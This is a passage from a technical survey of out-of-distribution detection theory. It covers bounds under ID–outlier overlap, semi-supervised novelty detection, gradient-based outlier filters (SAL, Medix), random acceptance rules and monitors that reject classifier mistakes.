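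Even with the best score, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least the overlap mass V, so a detector with false-alarm rate t catches at most a fraction 1 − V + t of the outliers. If V is 0.4, a detector with 5% false alarms misses at least 35% of them.

### Labelled outliers

If the designer also has labelled outliers from the distribution that will appear at test time, and knows α, the task is ordinary binary classification. The learner can proceed as it did when it knew the outlier distribution, except that it estimates the miss rate from the labelled outliers. If H has finite VC dimension, the excess risk again goes to zero as the two samples grow, with or without overlap. The proportion of outliers in the training data need not equal α, because the learner weights the two error rates by 1−α and α.

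When the outliers lie in an unknown half of the interval, one labelled outlier is enough to identify that half. Knowing the half removes the excess risk but not the Bayes error, which is ¼ at α = ½.

Labelled outliers do not reveal α if somebody chose how many to collect. They also may not resemble the outliers that arrive later. Let D_O′ be the distribution of the auxiliary outliers and let τ be the total variation distance between D_O and D_O′. For any detector, the miss rates under the two distributions differ by at most τ, because τ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of inputs. The mixed risks therefore differ by at most ατ. This difference can count against the learner twice, once because its detector looks better on the auxiliary outliers than it really is, and once because the best detector looks worse. It follows that

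excess risk at test time ≤ excess risk on the auxiliary task + 2ατ.

With α = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, the mismatch adds at most 0.06, regardless of sample size. The factor of 2 in 2ατ is sometimes necessary. Suppose every ID input and every auxiliary outlier is the same printed zero, and every real outlier is a K. At α = ½, all detectors have a risk of ½ on the auxiliary task, so the learner may choose one that flags zeros and accepts Ks. That detector is wrong on every test input, while the opposite detector makes no errors, so the chosen detector's excess risk is 1, which equals 2ατ.

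A detector that accepts everything has a risk of at most α and needs no outlier examples. The bound on the mismatch is therefore useful only when τ is below ½. Auxiliary photographs from a different collection could easily be further than ½ from the real outliers. Training on them may still help, since the bound covers the worst case, but the bound does not guarantee that it will.

### What an unlabelled batch adds

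Test inputs are often easier to collect than labelled outliers. Suppose the learner has a large unlabelled batch drawn from the mixture of ID inputs and outliers, as well as its ID sample. If m is the density of the mixture, then

m(x) / f_I(x) = (1−α) + α f_O(x) / f_I(x).

The right-hand side increases with the likelihood ratio f_O/f_I, so ranking inputs by m/f_I gives the same order as ranking them by that ratio. The learner can approximate this order by training a classifier to separate the ID sample from the unlabelled batch, even though the batch also contains ID inputs.

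*Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) introduced this reduction to binary classification, and *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) developed it further. The user sets a false-alarm rate. Among the rules with that rate, the one that flags the most unlabelled inputs also catches the most outliers, because all of these rules flag the same proportion of ID inputs. With enough data, the detector approaches the best detection rate possible at that false-alarm rate, whatever the outlier distribution. Overlap lowers this best rate, but the detector still approaches it.

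The method needs more data when outliers are rare. To estimate the detection rate, the learner takes the proportion of the batch that was flagged, subtracts the part due to ID inputs, and divides by α. At α = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the proportion flagged becomes an error of 0.1 in the detection rate. The method also requires the outliers in the batch to follow the same distribution as later ones.

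### Outliers that look like ID data

An unlabelled batch may still leave α unknown, and the detector with the lowest mixed risk depends on α. Return to the form on which a printed zero and a capital O look identical, but suppose now that the designer doesn't know how often each letter occurs. In a very large batch, 90% of the characters are rings and 10% are other letters. Perhaps 10% of the inputs are letters and none of them is an O. Or perhaps 80% are letters, and seven in eight of those are Os. Both explanations give exactly the same batch, but they call for different decisions about the ring:

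| | Mixed risk if α = 0.1 | Mixed risk if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the ring | 0 | 0.7 |
| Flag the ring | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Best possible | 0 | 0.2 |

Even a detector that flags rings at random has an excess risk of at least 0.32 in one of the two cases, no matter how large the batch is.

*Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) identifies when this problem arises. Suppose two outlier shares α < α′ fit the same mixture, with outlier distributions D_O and D_O′. Equating the two mixtures and solving for D_O′ gives

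D_O′ = ((α′−α) D_I + α D_O) / α′.

The outlier distribution with the larger share therefore contains a portion distributed exactly like ID data. If the designer can rule out every such outlier distribution, the mixture determines α. Otherwise, a natural convention is to choose the largest possible ID share, which gives α = 0.1 on the form. This is the smallest outlier share consistent with the batch, so the true share may be higher.

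Test inputs can determine α even when outliers overlap the ID distribution. If ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and outliers are uniform on [0.8, 1.8], only ID inputs fall below 0.8. The density of test inputs there is 1−α, so a large batch gives an accurate estimate of α. For two bell curves with the same spread and different centres, the mixture also determines α in principle, but the evidence comes from the far tail, where outliers become negligible compared with ID inputs. A batch of realistic size may contain few inputs from that region.

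### Guaranteeing detection instead

Liu and colleagues guarantee only the detection rate, so they do not need the exact α. An upper bound is enough, provided that ID inputs do not tend to have higher anomaly scores than the mixture. If the bound is too high, the algorithm overestimates how many outliers look normal, so it flags more inputs than necessary. The guarantee also holds if α changes later, as long as the outlier distribution stays the same.

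In the form example, suppose the designer knows only that α is at most 0.8. Rings could then make up seven in eight outliers, so the detector must flag the ring to guarantee catching 95% of outliers. If there are in fact no Os, flagging the ring does not raise the detection rate, and every zero becomes a false alarm.

The theorem also requires large samples. For a detection rate within five percentage points of the target with 95% confidence, it requires about 7,900 examples in each of the two training sets when α is 0.5, about 315,000 when α is 0.1, and about 35 million when α is 0.01. Its assumptions are weak, so easier problems may need far less data.

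### Filtering outliers from unlabelled data

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a method called SAL, for "Separate and Learn". SAL first trains a neural network to classify labelled ID data. For each unlabelled input, it treats the network's own prediction as the label and computes the gradient of the loss, which describes how the network's weights would have to change to fit that input better. It then subtracts the average ID gradient and finds the direction along which the differences are greatest. Inputs with large differences in this direction become candidate outliers, and a second classifier learns to separate them from the ID data.

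The guarantee depends on a number ζ. For every classifier with a low ID loss, the average gradients on the ID data and on the unlabelled mixture must differ by more than ζ. Let R* be the lowest achievable ID loss, β a limit on how quickly the gradient can change, T the filter's threshold and M′ an upper limit on its score. With unlimited data, the proportion of ID inputs that the filter wrongly selects is at most 8βR*/T, and the proportion of outliers that it misses is at most

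max(0, 1 − Δ/α) / (1 − T/M′), where Δ = 0.98η²ζ² − 8βR*

and η is a constant between 0 and 1. If ζ is too small, Δ is no longer positive and the second bound rises to 1 or more, which guarantees nothing. Outliers that look like ID data have this effect. Because the unlabelled data are a mixture, their average gradient differs from the ID average by α times the difference between outliers and ID inputs, and ID-like outliers contribute nothing to that difference.

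Theorem 2 needs a limit on the size of the gradients, for example that M′ is at most 1. Without one, the theorem gives a miss bound of zero whenever ζ is at least 2.011√(8βR*) + 1.011√α, which cannot be right for every loss function. Suppose R* is zero and half of the outliers follow the ID distribution exactly. The filter almost never selects ID inputs, so it almost never selects these outliers either, and it misses at least half of all outliers. But multiplying the loss by a large enough constant still satisfies the condition, because ζ grows by the same factor while √α stays the same. With the gradient limit, the miss bound reaches zero only if practically every outlier has the highest possible score, which leaves no room for ID-like outliers.

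The guarantee for the second classifier compares its risk with the lowest achievable sum of the losses on ID inputs and on outliers. The sum weights both kinds of error equally, so the learner need not know α to minimise it, but the resulting detector may be far from the best one for the actual outlier share.

SAL works well in experiments where the unlabelled and test outliers come from the same dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and 10% outliers in the unlabelled set, it missed 1.9% of outliers on average at a 5% false-alarm rate, while the best method trained only on ID data missed 42.8%. SAL's filter was less accurate. When the outliers were texture images, the filter missed 17% of them with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 30% with CIFAR-100. All five outlier collections differ clearly from the ID photographs, so these results are little evidence of how SAL performs under overlap.

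Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, replace the search for a direction with a median, which is less sensitive to extreme values. Their filter removes unlabelled inputs until the median gradient of the rest is close to the ID average. They bound the errors of an ideal version of this filter, assuming the average outlier gradient is well separated from the ID average. As the unlabelled set grows, the bound on the proportion of ID inputs wrongly removed approaches α/(1−α), and the bound on missed outliers approaches (1−α)/(2α) plus a term that shrinks as the separation grows.

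These bounds are too weak to guarantee useful filtering. At α = 0.1, the bound on the miss rate is at least 4.5, although a miss rate cannot exceed 1. For any α, the two bounds add up to at least √2, or about 1.41, while flagging inputs at random gives error rates that add up to 1. In practice the method does much better than the theorems guarantee. With equal numbers of ID images and outliers in the unlabelled set, the full detector missed 5.4% of outliers on CIFAR-100 and 0.8% on CIFAR-10.

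### Accepting at random

Garov and Chaudhuri question whether a detector should have to guess which distribution an input in the overlap came from. Even someone who knew both distributions could only treat the input's origin as random. Like Seleznova and colleagues, they add that a classifier will usually treat identical inputs alike, whatever their source.

They suggest that the detector should instead accept inputs at a set rate, in such a way that the accepted inputs follow a distribution close to D_I. They give the acceptance rate as α, but matching the share of ID inputs requires 1−α. A detector can then meet the goal exactly by accepting each input x with probability

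(1−α) f_I(x) / m(x),

which is the probability that x is an ID input. In the example of two overlapping intervals, the densities are equal in the shared stretch, so at α = 0.1 the detector accepts 90% of the inputs there. The accepted inputs are uniform on [0, 1], just like the ID data.

This goal suits a system whose accepted inputs, taken together, must resemble the training data, but it does not give the lowest error rate on individual inputs. With an overlap mass of 0.2 and α = 0.1, the random rule has a mixed risk of 0.036, compared with 0.02 for the best detector. In general, the random rule's risk is at most twice the Bayes error. The acceptance probability still depends on α and the outlier distribution, so a learner with only ID data cannot calculate it.

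### Rejecting the classifier's mistakes

Garov and Chaudhuri also suggest making the loss depend on how hard an outlier is to classify. An outlier that lies among many ID inputs of one class, far from any other class, may be easy to label correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) go further and drop the distinction between ID inputs and outliers. Their ideal monitor rejects an input exactly when the classifier would label it wrongly.

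They illustrate the difference with CIFAR-10 photographs at increasing levels of brightness. The classifier labels 93.7% of the original photographs correctly, 80.4% at the second level, 55.2% at the third and 37.9% at the fourth. Suppose half of the inputs are originals, half are second-level photographs, and a perfect outlier detector flags all the brightened ones. The classifier would have labeled about 80% of the flagged photographs correctly. The detector also accepts every misclassified original, so it catches only about three quarters of the classifier's mistakes.

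For this goal, overlap can help. Suppose every input has one correct label, whichever source it comes from, and the outlier density is never more than M times the ID density. Then any set of inputs, including those that the monitor accepts and the classifier gets wrong, is at most M times as probable under D_O as under D_I. The designer can estimate the rate of these mistakes on ID inputs from labelled ID data. If it is 1%, the rate on outliers is at most M%. The designer has to know M, but needs neither outlier examples nor the value of α. If outliers fall outside the ID support, no finite M exists and the guarantee no longer holds.

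The assumption that each input has one correct label fails when a new class looks like an old one. The label "zero" is right for a ring if the writer meant a zero and wrong if the writer meant an O, so the monitor, like an outlier detector, would have to give different answers for identical images. Even when the assumption holds, the monitor isn't guaranteed to detect a change in the source of the inputs. If a fault brightens every picture but the classifier still labels them correctly, an ideal monitor raises no alarm.
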